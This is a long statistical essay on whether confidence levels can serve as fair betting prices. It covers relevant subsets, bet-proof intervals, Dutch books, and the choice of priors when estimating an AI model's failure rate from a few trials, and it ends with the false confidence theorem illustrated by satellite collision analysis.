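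One improvement is to cut off the impossible positions whenever the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres then give an interval from 1 to 1.5, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres. The conditional coverage is 5% in the first case, while in the second the hatch is certain to be inside the interval. Someone who receives only the interval and its 50% level cannot tell which case applies.

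Morey and colleagues describe a third mistake, the "likelihood fallacy", which is assuming that the values inside the interval are plausible and those outside are not. One of their examples is a procedure that Steiger published in 2004, which social scientists can find in standard software. It estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores is due to differences between groups. In an example with three groups of ten people, the 68% interval runs from 0 to 0.01. A Bayesian credible interval for the same data is much wider, because 30 people are too few for such a precise estimate. If the groups differ slightly less, Steiger's interval becomes empty. Morey and colleagues found several published articles that reported intervals with a lower end stuck at 0 without warning readers about them.

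### Do the examples just use bad procedures?

Critics reply that no competent statistician would use these intervals. A blog post, *Statistics Wars and Submarines*, objects that real data rarely resemble the bubbles, that nobody would choose a 50% level when lives are at stake, and that the rescuers should drop the line midway between the bubbles whichever interval they prefer. The midpoint is the right place to drop the line, but the price of a ticket on the interval still depends on the distance between the bubbles.

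The post also argues that using a long-run frequency for a single case is not a fallacy "without any other relevant information". Thorn's account of direct inference supports this, and Morey and colleagues go too far if they mean that this inference is never reasonable. But the condition is hard to meet. The post compares a confidence interval to a positive pregnancy test with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and treats a 99.9% chance of pregnancy as the natural reading. If 100,000 women who are not pregnant take the test, along with 10 who are, about 10 of the first group will test positive, so only around half of the positive results will be right. The false-positive rate alone is therefore not enough to decide what odds to accept on a bet that a woman who tests positive is pregnant.

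Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, makes a more technical case against a simpler example similar to the submarine one. In that example, two readings each fall exactly one unit above or below θ, with equal probability. If they differ, θ must be the midpoint. If they agree, the rule guesses that θ is one unit below them. The rule has 75% coverage, but anyone who sees the readings knows that the guess has a 100% chance of being right if they differ and a 50% chance if they agree.

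Spanos considers the example rigged because the range of possible readings depends on θ, so the data can rule out some values of θ with certainty, unlike in the more regular models that statisticians normally use. Spanos also objects that no optimality criterion leads to this rule, and that quoting 100% and 50% illegitimately assigns probabilities to a constant.

The objection about constants is mistaken because the 100% and 50% figures are frequencies over possible data, just as the 75% is. With θ fixed, there are four equally likely pairs of readings. The rule is right for both pairs in which the readings differ and for one of the two in which they agree.

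The objection to the model is stronger. In a test of 20 trials, every count from 0 to 20 is possible at any failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, so no count can prove that the interval contains the true rate. The submarine example therefore doesn't show how wrong the 95% might be for a binomial test.

The faults are harder to blame on incompetence, because procedures that rank best by Neyman's criterion or by length also have them. Neyman compared procedures with the same coverage by how often they exclude false values. Morey and colleagues show that, by this standard, the best 50% procedure for the submarine is the one that cuts off impossible positions. When the bubbles are 1 metre apart, its intervals contain the true position only 11% of the time. A Bayesian procedure with 50% coverage at every distance ranks lower. For the same kind of problem, Fraser derives the 75% interval with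 the shortest average length, and it is empty a quarter of the time.

The physicists' limit is a better test of Spanos's reply than the submarine example, because it uses an ordinary normal model, has the greatest power of any one-sided limit, and was used in practice. According to Cousins, the Particle Data Group abandoned it in its reference work in the 1980s, but the ATLAS experiment at CERN published searches in 2011 that used modified versions. Feldman and Cousins proposed a better procedure, whose intervals are never empty and still have exactly 95% coverage, though they sometimes exclude zero when the reading is high. Physicists who choose these intervals want more than coverage and power. When a reader of Andrew Gelman's blog objected that no sane person would use the submarine intervals, Morey and colleagues replied that this was their point, since confidence theory can justify them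 anyway.

Even the standard interval for the mean of normal data, Student's t, has a mild form of the problem. It estimates the population's spread from the sample, so a sample with too little spread gives an interval that is too short. With 10 observations, coverage is about 89% when the sample's standard deviation is 0.7 times the true one and 99.8% when it is 1.4 times. A researcher usually doesn't know that ratio. But Morey and colleagues point out that for any cutoff in length fixed in advance, intervals shorter than the cutoff have coverage under 95% and longer ones have coverage over 95%, whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. If the cutoff is very large relative to the true spread, nearly every interval counts as short, and coverage among the short ones is barely below 95%. The critics are right that for a competent choice of interval like this one, the error will often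 be too small to matter.

For the evaluator with 1 failure in 20 trials, the narrowest class that the data define is all tests with exactly 1 failure. These tests all give the same interval, so at any fixed failure rate, either all of their intervals contain the rate or none do. Their conditional coverage is 100% or 0%, and the evaluator doesn't know which. Thorn describes a rule by Henry Kyburg for such cases, under which a narrower class whose frequency could be anything from 0% to 100% does not override a broader class with a known frequency. By that rule, this narrow class gives the evaluator no reason to abandon the 95%, but knowledge from outside the test can. Suppose the evaluator has records of many similar models that also failed once in 20 trials, and later testing established their true failure rates. The share of those models with a rate between 0.1% and 24.9% is then a better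 basis for the price.

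## When is the confidence level a safe betting price?

The confidence level is a safe price when no visible feature of the data shifts coverage in the same direction at every true value. An opponent who knows only the data and the statistical model then has no bet that wins on average at every true value. The usual interval for the mean of normal data with a known spread meets this condition, but the Wald interval with 20 trials does not. The Clopper-Pearson interval is safe from opponents who bet that 95% is too high, but not from those who bet that it is too low. In every case, an opponent who knows more about the true value can still profit.

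### Buehler's game

Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, studied confidence levels as prices in a game between two players, Peter and Paul. Quiring (1972), in *Coherent Odds and Bayesian Odds*, a thesis that Buehler supervised, describes such a game in detail. For a confidence interval, one round goes as follows:

1. A master of ceremonies picks the true value θ and keeps it secret.
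2. The master draws data from the model at that θ and shows them to both players.
3. Peter computes the interval and posts its confidence level, say 0.95, as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the interval contains θ.
4. Paul looks at the data and decides whether to buy a ticket from Peter, sell him one or pass.
5. The master reveals θ, and the players settle.

Peter has to post 0.95 for every data set, while Paul can pick the data sets on which to bet. Paul's average gain per round at a given true value is

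G(θ) = E[ b(X) · (hit(X, θ) − 0.95) | θ ],

where hit(X, θ) is 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it does not, and b(X) is 1 when Paul buys, −1 when he sells and 0 when he passes.

Paul does not know θ either, so his strategy beats Peter's price only if G(θ) is positive at every θ. A strategy that profits when the failure rate is 30% and loses when it is 5% is a gamble on the failure rate. If coverage is exactly 95% at every θ and Paul trades every time without looking at the data, his average gain is 0. To make an average profit, he needs a feature of the data that shows when the price is wrong.

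### Two draws from three integers

*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives a simple example in which the unknown θ is an integer. Each of two independent draws is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, and the interval runs from the smaller draw to the larger. The interval misses θ only when both draws equal θ − 1 or both equal θ + 1, which are two of the nine equally likely pairs. Coverage is therefore 7/9, or about 78%.

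Paul can see how far apart the draws are, and this changes the odds:

| Distance between draws | Probability | Conditional coverage | Paul's move at a price of 7/9 | His average gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/9 | 1/3 | Sell | 4/9 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 1 | Buy | 2/9 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1 | Buy | 2/9 |

If the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, yet Peter still sells for 7/9 a ticket that is certain to pay 1. If both draws are 3, he pays 7/9 for a ticket that pays out in only a third of such cases. Paul gains about 0.30 per round on average, whatever θ is, because he can use the distance between the draws, just as a gambler on the lost submarine could use the distance between the bubbles.

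### Relevant subsets

The formal name for a feature that Paul can exploit is a relevant subset. Buehler (1977), in *On the Nonexistence of Relevant Subsets in Location Models*, defines it as a set R of possible data sets for which there is a fixed margin ε > 0 such that either

P( interval contains θ | data in R, θ ) ≥ γ + ε for every θ, or

P( interval contains θ | data in R, θ ) ≤ γ − ε for every θ,

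where γ is the confidence level. In the integer example, pairs of equal draws form a relevant subset with a margin of 4/9. The negative readings of the particle physicists form another. Their 95% limits have coverage of at most 90% after a negative reading, so the margin is 0.05.

The requirement "for every θ" rules out features that help Paul only if he already knows θ, such as a count of exactly 1 failure in 20 trials.

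The fixed margin excludes features whose effect shrinks toward zero at some true values. Whether to exclude them is partly a matter of taste, and Robinson (1979), in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures*, distinguished three grades of winning strategy.

| Grade | Paul's average gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semirelevant | Never negative, and positive at some true value | Selling tickets on t intervals shorter than a fixed cutoff |
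| Relevant | At least ε per ticket traded, at every true value | Selling tickets after negative readings in the physicists' problem |
| Super-relevant | At least ε per round, at every true value, including rounds when Paul passes | Buying and selling by distance in the integer example |

Each grade includes the ones below it in the table. The physicists' case shows the difference between a gain per ticket and a gain per round. Paul gains at least 0.05 on every ticket he sells, but if the true value is 5, a negative reading occurs less than once in a million rounds, so Peter's losses per round are negligible. In the integer example, Peter loses heavily at every true value.

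### Even the t interval has a relevant subset

With two observations and a 50% level, Student's t interval runs from the smaller observation to the larger. Each observation is equally likely to be above or below the true mean, so coverage is exactly 50%.

Buehler and Feddersen found a relevant subset for this interval in 1963. Brown (1967) reports in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* that they considered only samples whose mean is close to zero compared with their spread. Among those samples, coverage is above 51.8% whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. If the true mean is far from zero, a sample usually qualifies because its spread came out unusually large, which also makes the interval long. If the true mean is near zero, the qualifying intervals tend to lie close to the true mean. Paul could replace zero with any other reference value that he fixes in advance. Brown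 extended the result to all confidence levels and sample sizes.

The finding mattered more for theory than for practice. According to Zabell (1992), Ronald Fisher thought in 1956 that "recognizable subsets", his name for a similar idea, would finally justify turning a probability about the data into a probability about the unknown value. His argument depended on an intuition that Buehler and Feddersen proved false. In practice, a buyer who pays 0.50 for tickets on these samples is guaranteed an average gain of only about 0.018 per ticket.

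The error is also in the safer direction, because the interval contains the mean more often than its level suggests. Robinson (1976) proved that t intervals have no relevant subset in which they contain the mean less often than their level. Paul can still gain by selling tickets on short t intervals, but no fixed margin of gain holds at every true spread, so that bet is only semirelevant. In *Increasing the Confidence in Student's t Interval*, Goutis and Casella (1992) showed how to state a higher confidence in the t interval than its nominal level.

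Bornholt (2021) reports in *Confidences in Hypotheses* that Robinson and James Bondar both considered a ban on relevant subsets too strict because it would eliminate the t interval. Bornholt bans only super-relevant strategies, which still excludes the severe cases. Ignoring bets that the confidence level is too low would also save the t interval.

### Bet-proof intervals

Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, take the second approach. In their version, an inspector sees the data and the interval and may object that the interval misses the true value. She cannot bet that the interval contains it, because a 95% confidence level only guarantees coverage of at least 95%, so higher coverage is allowed. A correct objection to a 95% interval earns her 1, and a mistaken one costs her 1/19. These are the same odds Paul gets when he sells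 a ticket for 0.95. A procedure is bet-proof if no strategy of objections gives her a positive average gain at every possible true value.

A procedure is bet-proof if, for some prior, its interval contains a 95% Bayesian credible set for every possible data set. Whatever data the inspector objects to, the posterior probability that she is right is then at most 5%, so at these odds her winnings averaged over the prior are not positive. They therefore cannot be positive at every true value.

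Earlier work, including Buehler's and Robinson's, also showed the converse, that under technical conditions every bet-proof interval contains a credible set for some prior. Quiring describes a similar result for games in which Paul can bet both ways and there are finitely many possible data sets and true values. In these games, Peter's prices are safe exactly when they are posterior probabilities for some prior, even if he never thought of one.

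A procedure that ignores the data shows how much an inspector can win. It reports the whole range of possible values with probability 95% and an empty interval otherwise, so its coverage is exactly 95%. The inspector objects only to the empty intervals and earns 0.05 per round on average. Müller and Norets prove that she cannot earn more than this against any 95% procedure.

They then examined intervals that economists had proposed for three difficult problems and found that none was bet-proof. One problem is estimating the effect of a cause by using an outside factor that only weakly influences that cause. The popular Anderson-Rubin interval covers the true value exactly 95% of the time, but it sometimes includes every possible value. Since those intervals always contain the true value, the others must contain it less than 95% of the time. If the outside factor has no influence at all, the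 interval includes everything in about 85% of samples, and coverage in the rest is only about 66%. When the factor is very weak, the inspector's average winnings come close to the maximum of 0.05. But if she has to accept the odds for a 90% interval, almost none of her sure profit remains.

In another problem, a quantity is known only to lie between two bounds, both measured with error, so the measured lower bound is sometimes above the measured upper bound. One published interval for the quantity is empty when this happens by a wide margin. It is empty at most 0.28% of the time, and the inspector makes most of her gains from intervals that are not empty but too short. Müller had helped design an alternative that is never empty, but its coverage is below 85% when the measured bounds cross by more than two standard errors.

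The third problem is to estimate how long shocks persist in an economic series. The inspector could win substantial amounts against two intervals that researchers routinely use, even at odds that were unfavourable to her. For each problem, Müller and Norets built a replacement interval by extending a credible interval just enough to reach 95% coverage at every true value. For the series, the replacement was shorter on average than both existing intervals, by up to 11% for one and 7% for the other. For the weak outside factor, it was longer on some samples, by 20% in one example, because the published interval had understated the uncertainty there.

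### A guaranteed loss in a betting market

Buehler's Paul wins only on average. Pawitan and colleagues ask for more protection, using the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that betting prices should obey the rules of probability. For example, someone who buys a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if it rains, and another for 0.60 that pays 1 if it doesn't, loses 0.20 either way.

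This argument does not show that Peter's price is wrong in the integer example. Suppose both draws are 3. If he prices a bet that the interval contains θ at 7/9 and a bet that it doesn't at 2/9, his prices add up to 1, and no single opponent can be sure of a profit from that one pair of draws. Pawitan and colleagues therefore add a betting market in which everyone knows the data and the model. They argue that its players would notice that the draws are equal and settle on a price of 1/3 for the first bet. An agent could then sell Peter that bet for 7/9, buy it in the market for 1/3 and keep 4/9 whatever θ is.

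They call a confidence level "epistemic" if it is safe from this kind of Dutch book, and they prove a theorem about when it is. It starts with a summary of the data, T, that tends to be larger when θ is larger. After observing the value t, calculate

C(θ; t) = P( T ≥ t | θ )

for every θ. If this rises from 0 to 1 as θ goes from its lowest to its highest possible value, it has the form of a probability distribution for θ, and its slope is called the confidence density. For a single normal reading with a standard deviation of 1, the density is a bell curve centred on the reading, and the usual interval of the reading plus or minus 1.96 contains 95% of it. Dividing the density by the probability of the data at each θ gives what they call the implied prior. In this example it is flat, so the confidence density equals the posterior from a flat prior.

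The theorem applies to intervals that contain a share γ of the confidence density for every data set, where the density uses all the information in the data. If T is continuous and some technical conditions hold, these intervals have no relevant subset. The proof is by contradiction. If a relevant subset existed, it could be cut into cells so small that the implied prior hardly varies within a cell, and at least one cell would also be a relevant subset. But averaging over θ with the implied prior gives that cell a coverage close to γ, which contradicts the fixed margin that a relevant subset requires.

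If T is also sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information in the data about θ, coverage equals γ as well, and the confidence level passes both tests. When no single sufficient summary exists, the problem can often be fixed by conditioning on a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ, as in Cox's example of the two instruments. In the integer example, that feature is the distance between the draws. Once Peter prices the interval at 1/3 or 1 according to that distance, Paul has nothing left to exploit.

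The theorem's conditions exclude quantities that cannot be negative, because C(θ; t) then does not start at 0 and so is not a proper distribution. After the physicists' reading of −1.6, for example, it already equals 0.945 at the lowest possible value. The conditions also exclude the t interval, which has a second unknown, the standard deviation.

Most importantly for an evaluator, a count of failures is discrete. In an appendix on counts, Pawitan and colleagues find that the coverage of mid-P intervals fluctuates above and below 95% as the failure rate changes. This is reassuring, but it only rules out Paul winning by always buying or always selling.

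With counts, the interval also depends on when the evaluator planned to stop. Suppose the plan was to stop at the first failure, which came on trial 20. The record is again 1 failure in 20 trials, and its probability depends on θ in the same way up to a constant factor, so a given prior leads to the same posterior. But the mid-P interval is now about 0.13% to 17.3%, instead of 0.25% to 22.3% for a test fixed at 20 trials. Pawitan and colleagues accept this difference because the two designs are different models. Anyone who thinks only the observed results should affect the price will find it harder to accept.

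### What the protection is worth

Prices other than the confidence level can also be safe against Paul. Robinson proved that posterior probabilities from any proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) also leave no relevant subsets. For example, a normal reading of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 95% interval of 1.04 to 4.96. Someone whose prior is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would price the ticket at about 0.74. Paul cannot reliably beat either this person or someone who posts 0.95.

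An agent can buy the ticket from the person who says 0.74 and sell it to the person who says 0.95. Pawitan and colleagues consider the first person the victim, because the market price is 0.95. They assume that the market's players know only the data and the model. If the players shared the background knowledge behind the prior, the ticket would trade near 0.74, and the person who posts 0.95 would be the one certain to lose money. The theorem doesn't determine the market price, because it shows only that the data contain no relevant subset, not what other people know.

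A commenter on Andrew Gelman's post *How to interpret confidence intervals?* (2017) offered bet-proofness as the legitimate reading of an observed interval in standard problems. It is a legitimate reading, and it applies to the observed interval because the inspector objects after seeing the data. But bet-proofness means only that she has no sure way to profit from the data, which is a weaker claim than that 95% is the right probability.

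Bickel's practical rule in *Coherent frequentism* (2009) is that a 95% interval supports a 95% degree of certainty if odds of 19 to 1 are approximately fair given the available information. The rule excludes intervals with far too much coverage, intervals with obvious faults and intervals that ignore substantial knowledge about the unknown value. Bickel accepts that small relevant subsets are everywhere and treats the confidence level as an approximation. This seems right for the t interval, since the known margins are small or shrink toward zero. For a test with few trials, the amounts of extra coverage and outside knowledge both need checking.

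### Wald and Clopper-Pearson with 20 trials

Paul can easily profit by betting against the Wald interval. After 0 failures in 20 trials, the interval contains only the value 0. If Paul sells a ticket for 0.95 whenever he sees no failures, he never has to pay out as long as the true rate is above 0. At a true rate of 5%, he sees no failures in 36% of tests and gains 0.34 per test on average. Against a 99% Wald interval, he can profit on average without looking at the data, because the interval's coverage with 20 trials is below 99% at every rate strictly between 0 and 1.

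Peter's one defence is that Paul's bet does not win at every conceivable rate, since Paul loses 0.05 on each ticket if the model's failure rate is exactly 0. Someone who, before the trials, gave a probability of 47.5% to a rate of exactly 0 and spread the rest evenly from 0 to 1 would find 0.95 a fair price after 0 failures. A weakness of bet-proofness as a standard is that a prior nobody involved holds may justify a price. An evaluator who thinks that any model can fail occasionally should treat the Wald interval as beaten.

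The Clopper-Pearson interval is bet-proof, meaning that Paul has no strategy of selling tickets at 0.95 that wins at every failure rate. This follows from the result of Müller and Norets, because the interval contains the uniform-prior credible interval for each of the 21 possible counts. With x failures in n trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper end is the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. The credible interval uses x + 1 and n − x + 1, which puts more weight on low rates, so its upper end is lower. The same argument, with failures and successes swapped, applies to the lower end.

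Peter can win by buying the tickets. With 20 trials, Clopper-Pearson coverage is lowest, at 95.8%, when the failure rate is about 49% or 51%. If Peter sells tickets at 0.95 after every test, he therefore loses at least 0.008 per ticket on average at every rate, and 0.034 if the rate is 5%. So the evaluator can safely pay 0.95 for a ticket against opponents with the same data and model, but should ask for more when selling one. After 1 failure in 20 trials, someone with the uniform prior would price the ticket at 0.98. Bickel's theory allows for this by giving a statement separate buying and selling prices when no exact interval exists.

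The protection also depends on the binomial model. When trials fail together, as with 4 prompts run 5 times each, coverage can be far below 95%. An opponent who knows how the evaluator chose the prompts can then sell tickets at 0.95 with a clear advantage.

Knowledge about the failure rate itself is just as useful to an opponent. Suppose an engineer has run thousands of trials on the same model and knows it fails about 30% of the time. If the evaluator's 20 trials show 1 failure, the engineer can sell tickets on the range from 0.1% to 24.9% at 0.95 and never pay out. This profit does not come from a relevant subset, and no choice of confidence procedure would prevent it. The evaluator would have to find out what the engineer knows and include it in the price.

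## What should an evaluator with background knowledge bet?

An evaluator who knows something about the model should price the ticket at the posterior probability, using a prior that expresses that knowledge. After 1 failure in 20 trials, many different priors put the price of a ticket on the Clopper-Pearson interval close to 1, but a prior strong enough to outweigh the 20 trials can lower it almost to 0. Choosing the prior is harder than the calculation, which is easy, and some statisticians argue that posteriors can mislead no matter which prior is used.

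### Updating a prior

For failure rates, the usual priors are beta distributions. Beta(a, b) gives each rate θ a density proportional to

θ^(a − 1) · (1 − θ)^(b − 1).

The binomial probability of x failures in n trials is proportional to θ^x · (1 − θ)^(n − x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

Each failure adds 1 to the first parameter, and each trial without a failure adds 1 to the second. The average failure rate under Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), so the prior acts like a record of a + b earlier trials, a of which failed. After x failures in n trials, the average is (a + x)/(a + b + n), which is also the probability that the next trial fails. For one failure in n trials and a uniform prior, *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives the probability that the next trial passes as n/(n + 2), or 91% when n is 20.

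The table applies the update to the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and two informed priors. Beta(1, 99) could represent experience with similar models that failed about once in 100 trials, and Beta(1, 9999) could represent a developer's conviction that this model fails about once in 10,000 trials.

| Prior | Average rate before | Posterior | Average rate after | 95% credible interval | Price of a ticket on 0.13% to 24.9% |
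|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.98 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | Beta(1.5, 19.5) | 7.1% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 0.99 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | Beta(2, 118) | 1.7% | 0.2% to 4.6% | 0.99 |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | Beta(2, 10018) | 0.02% | 0.002% to 0.06% | 0.00004 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval and its coverage are the same in every row because neither depends on the prior. The first three prices are similar, even though the average rates differ by a factor of five, because the interval is wide enough to contain nearly all of the probability in each of those posteriors. With the developer's prior, more than 99.99% of the posterior lies below 0.13%, outside the interval, so the ticket is almost worthless.

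### When the data conflict with the prior

Before betting at a probability of 0.00004, the evaluator should consider how well the prior predicted the data. The probability of exactly 1 failure in 20 trials is about 0.2% when averaged over Beta(1, 9999), compared with 14% over Beta(1, 99). A probability as low as 0.2% is a reason to check where the prior came from.

The prior may be right and the failure bad luck, which is most plausible if the developer did run 10,000 comparable trials. The failure could also be a scoring mistake. If the judge flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false flag in 20 trials is 2%, ten times the chance of a real failure under this prior. Or the developer's trials may have been easier than the evaluator's, in which case the prior describes a different failure rate.

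Replacing the prior after seeing the data is risky because the evaluator may use the same failure twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. It is better to include doubt about the prior from the start. Suppose the evaluator had initially given 90% probability to the developer's prior and 10% to Beta(1, 99). One failure is about 70 times as probable under Beta(1, 99), so the 10% grows to 89% and the ticket is worth 0.88. With an initial doubt of only 1%, the price would still be 0.41. The price of 0.00004 therefore requires near-certainty about the developer's prior as well as a low expected failure rate.

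### Learning the prior from earlier models

An evaluator can get a prior from earlier models' results by using a hierarchical model, which treats each model's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution. Suppose eight earlier models had failure rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%, each measured over thousands of trials. Their mean m is 4% and their standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points. A beta distribution with mean m that carries as much weight as s trials has variance m(1 − m)/(s + 1). Setting this equal to the observed variance gives s = 55, so the prior is Beta(2.2, 52.8).

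After 1 failure in 20 trials, the new model's posterior mean is 4.3%, with a 95% credible interval of 1.0% to 9.8%. The ticket on the Clopper-Pearson interval, 0.13% to 24.9%, is now worth more than 0.999. Using information from the earlier models makes the credible interval almost two thirds narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

Eight models are too few to determine the common distribution precisely, so a full hierarchical model also has priors for its average and for the number of trials the group is worth. Bowyer and colleagues use this structure for grouped benchmark questions, with a uniform prior for the model's overall accuracy. Their prior for the parameter that plays the role of s has an average of only 1, so the groups can differ widely unless the data show that they are alike.

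All this assumes that nothing known beforehand about the new model sets it apart from the old ones. A new training method or a new set of tools could break that assumption. If the new model's true rate is 20%, the most likely result is 4 failures in 20 trials, which gives a posterior average of 8.3% and a credible interval that ends at about 15%. The interval reaches 20% only if the test has 7 or more failures, which happens about 9% of the time. The 95% credible interval therefore has about 9% coverage for this model, because the 55 borrowed trials have more weight in the posterior than the 20 real ones.

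Under the prior, 4 or more failures had a probability of about 2%, so the conflict check should make the evaluator suspicious here too. An evaluator who doubts that the new model resembles the earlier ones can also give their records less weight. If those records count as 5.5 trials instead of 55, 4 failures give an average of 16.5% and an interval that includes 20%.

### When the two kinds of interval agree

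With enough data, the prior hardly matters. Under regularity conditions, posterior intervals and standard confidence intervals converge as the sample grows (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). With 100 failures in 2,000 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval and the uniform-prior credible interval both run from 4.1% to 6.0%. A Beta(1, 99) prior gives a credible interval of 3.9% to 5.8%, and a 0.94 probability that the Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true failure rate.

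How much data is enough depends on the prior. After the same 2,000 trials, Beta(1, 9999) still gives an average rate of 0.84% and a ticket price of essentially zero. If 5% of trials kept failing, it would take about 20 million trials before this prior shifted the estimate by only half a standard deviation.

A second way to reach agreement is to choose a matching prior, which is one whose credible intervals have the right coverage. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, give an example in which readings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. With the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/θ in this problem, the upper limit with 95% of the posterior below it also has exactly 95% coverage. In many other problems with one unknown, the Jeffreys prior matches approximately, and Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential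 models*, credits it with excellent large-sample properties.

Robert (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, considers the disagreement between Bayesians and frequentists over intervals usually quite limited, because their coverage statements agree to an order between 1/√n and 1/n. For 2,000 trials, these quantities are 0.02 and 0.0005, but for 20 trials they are 0.22 and 0.05. The actual error also depends on constants, but errors of that order are not small compared with the 5% that a 95% interval leaves out.

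With counts, no prior can make posterior probability match coverage exactly, because coverage jumps as the true failure rate changes. The Clopper-Pearson interval shows the size of the gap. Its lower end comes from the posterior for a Beta(0, 1) prior, and its upper end from the posterior for a Beta(1, 0) prior. Neither prior is proper, but the first acts like one extra pass and the second like one extra failure. After 1 failure in 20 trials, the posterior means are 4.8% and 9.5%, so changing the extra trial from a pass to a failure doubles the estimate. After 100 failures in 2,000 trials, the means are 5.00% and 5.05%.

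### Who chooses the prior?

The evaluator's result may decide whether a company can release a product, so the choice of prior is open to abuse. A developer who insists on Beta(1, 9999) would get a favorable result whatever the trials showed. Even if all 20 trials failed, the posterior average would be 0.2%, and the posterior probability of a rate below 1% would still exceed 99.9%. A critic could choose Beta(30, 70), which has an average of 30% and counts as much as 100 trials. After 1 failure in 20, the critic's price for the ticket on 0.13% to 24.9% would be 0.42.

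Default priors were meant to remove this choice. The oldest is the uniform prior, which follows the principle of indifference: possibilities that nobody has reason to distinguish get equal probability. In Bayes's example, the unknown was the resting place of a ball rolled on a level table, so equal probabilities described a physical process. For an AI model, the uniform prior gives a 50% probability to a failure rate above one half, and few evaluators believe that. According to Martin's review, statisticians still don't generally agree on which default priors are right, if any.

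In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) find that psychologists who use Bayesian methods seldom connect their priors to actual beliefs. They find weaknesses in three common defences of this practice. Default priors often perform well, but which one works best depends on the model. Large samples reduce the prior's influence, but many researchers have small samples. Trying several priors can show whether a conclusion is robust, but researchers usually try a few arbitrary ones, and someone can almost always find a strange prior that overturns the result.

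They recommend widening credible regions until the coverage is right at every possible true value. Coverage of at least 95% at every value is also at least 95% when averaged over any prior, but this protection applies before the data arrive. Under a Beta(1, 9999) prior, the Clopper-Pearson interval's average coverage is 99.8%, because 99.8% of tests have no failures and their intervals contain the rate. In the other 0.2% of tests, which include the evaluator's test with 1 failure, the interval almost always misses the rate.

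The objection to interested priors is strong, but refusing to use a prior doesn't answer the question of what to bet. Demanding evidence for the prior is more useful. Anyone who proposes a prior with the weight of 10,000 trials should be able to show something like 10,000 relevant trials, and should commit to the prior before the test.

### The false confidence theorem

A more fundamental objection applies to every prior. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) proved that any method that turns data into ordinary probabilities will reliably give high probability to some false statements. Ordinary probabilities are additive, so the probabilities of a statement and its opposite sum to 1.

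The theorem covers posteriors with a bounded density. For any true value θ and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a statement A that is false at θ and satisfies

P( posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α | θ ) ≥ p.

The proof uses a range around the true value so narrow that the posterior almost never gives it a probability above α. The statement that the true value lies outside the range is false, yet its posterior probability is almost always at least 1 − α. For example, if the true failure rate is 5% and the evaluator uses a uniform prior, the posterior gives a probability of at most 1.6% to a rate between 4.9% and 5.1%, however many of 20 trials fail. The false statement that the rate is outside this range therefore always gets a probability of at least 98.4%. More trials do not prevent this, because one can always choose a narrower range.

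*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) attributes the effect to the many possible rates that the false statement covers. The data don't fully rule out any of them, and their small probabilities add up to a large one.

This example should not worry a bettor much. Someone who doesn't know the rate has no reason to single out the range from 4.9% to 5.1%, and 0.98 is a sensible price for a bet against any range that narrow. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2019) concedes that the mere existence of such statements may not be a serious concern. In the 2025 review, Martin adds that false confidence also affects statements that are far from trivial, and that a small range can still contain the truth. The important question is whether false confidence affects statements that people act on.

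### Satellites on a collision course

Balch and colleagues give the example of two satellites about to pass close to each other. Analysts estimate the satellites' positions from noisy tracking data and calculate the probability that the distance between them will be less than their combined size. If the tracking is poor, the posterior spreads over a large area, and only a little of it falls within the small region where the satellites would collide.

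Suppose the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated probability of a collision is only 0.5%. The analyst will be at least 99.5% confident of a miss whatever the data show, even when the satellites are about to collide. Worse tracking data make a collision look even less likely. Balch and colleagues report that the ratio is usually above ten, because position errors are often hundreds of metres and satellites are only a few metres across.

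Analysts can compensate by acting on very small probabilities. A NASA team treated anything above 0.044% as high risk. According to Balch and colleagues, this threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions when the ratio is 10, 65% when it is 20, and none when it is above about 34. They instead recommend a manoeuvre whenever the two satellites' confidence regions overlap. At a high enough confidence level, this caps the rate of undetected collisions however poor the tracking is.

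In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) blame the prior for the Bayesian method's excessive confidence in a miss. A prior that is flat over positions favours large distances, because there is much more area far from a satellite than near it. They instead build a confidence distribution for the distance itself, which is a curve made from the confidence limits at every level. In a simulation with satellites that barely collide, this method gives more than 95% confidence in a miss in 5% of data sets, while the Bayesian method does so more often as the noise increases.

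Martin, Balch and Ferson accept in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021) that the method works for one-sided statements such as "the distance is below 2". But it fails for others. When the true distance is 2, it tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. So a better prior or a confidence distribution can give reliable confidence for the statement that matters most, but not for every statement at once.

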